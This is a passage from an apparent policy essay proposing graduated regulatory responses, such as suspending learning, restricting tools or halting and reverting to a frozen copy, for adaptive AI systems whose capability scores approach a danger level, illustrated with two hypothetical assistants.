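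The Commission's powers have a similar range. In September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could evaluate models and demand that companies reduce the risks. In extreme cases, it could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

A breach rule for adapting systems could follow the same pattern and add a response that suits them particularly well, which is to stop the learning but leave the system running:

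| Result of the comparison | Response |
|---|---|
| One alarm, far from the danger level | Suspend learning and test again with new questions |
| Confirmed gain, far from the danger level | Keep learning suspended and carry out a full assessment |
| Any credible gain close to the danger level | Restrict the risky tools or users until the assessment is complete |
| Score at or above the danger level, allowing for a safety margin | Halt the system or return it to the frozen copy |

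Under these rules, Assistant B would stay in use with its learning switched off while experts assessed it. Assistant A would stop at once. Restoring the frozen copy might not be enough, because the approved version's score of 68% is so close to the danger level that the regulator would have to review the original approval.

Suspending learning does little harm to most users, whose assistant would still work as well as it did the day before. But a system that detects fraud or new computer viruses may become less effective if it can't learn, so the operator might need permission to install specific, separately tested updates during the suspension. A regulator should also set a deadline for the assessment. Otherwise, an operator could keep a system in service indefinitely with a confirmed gain that the rule forbids.
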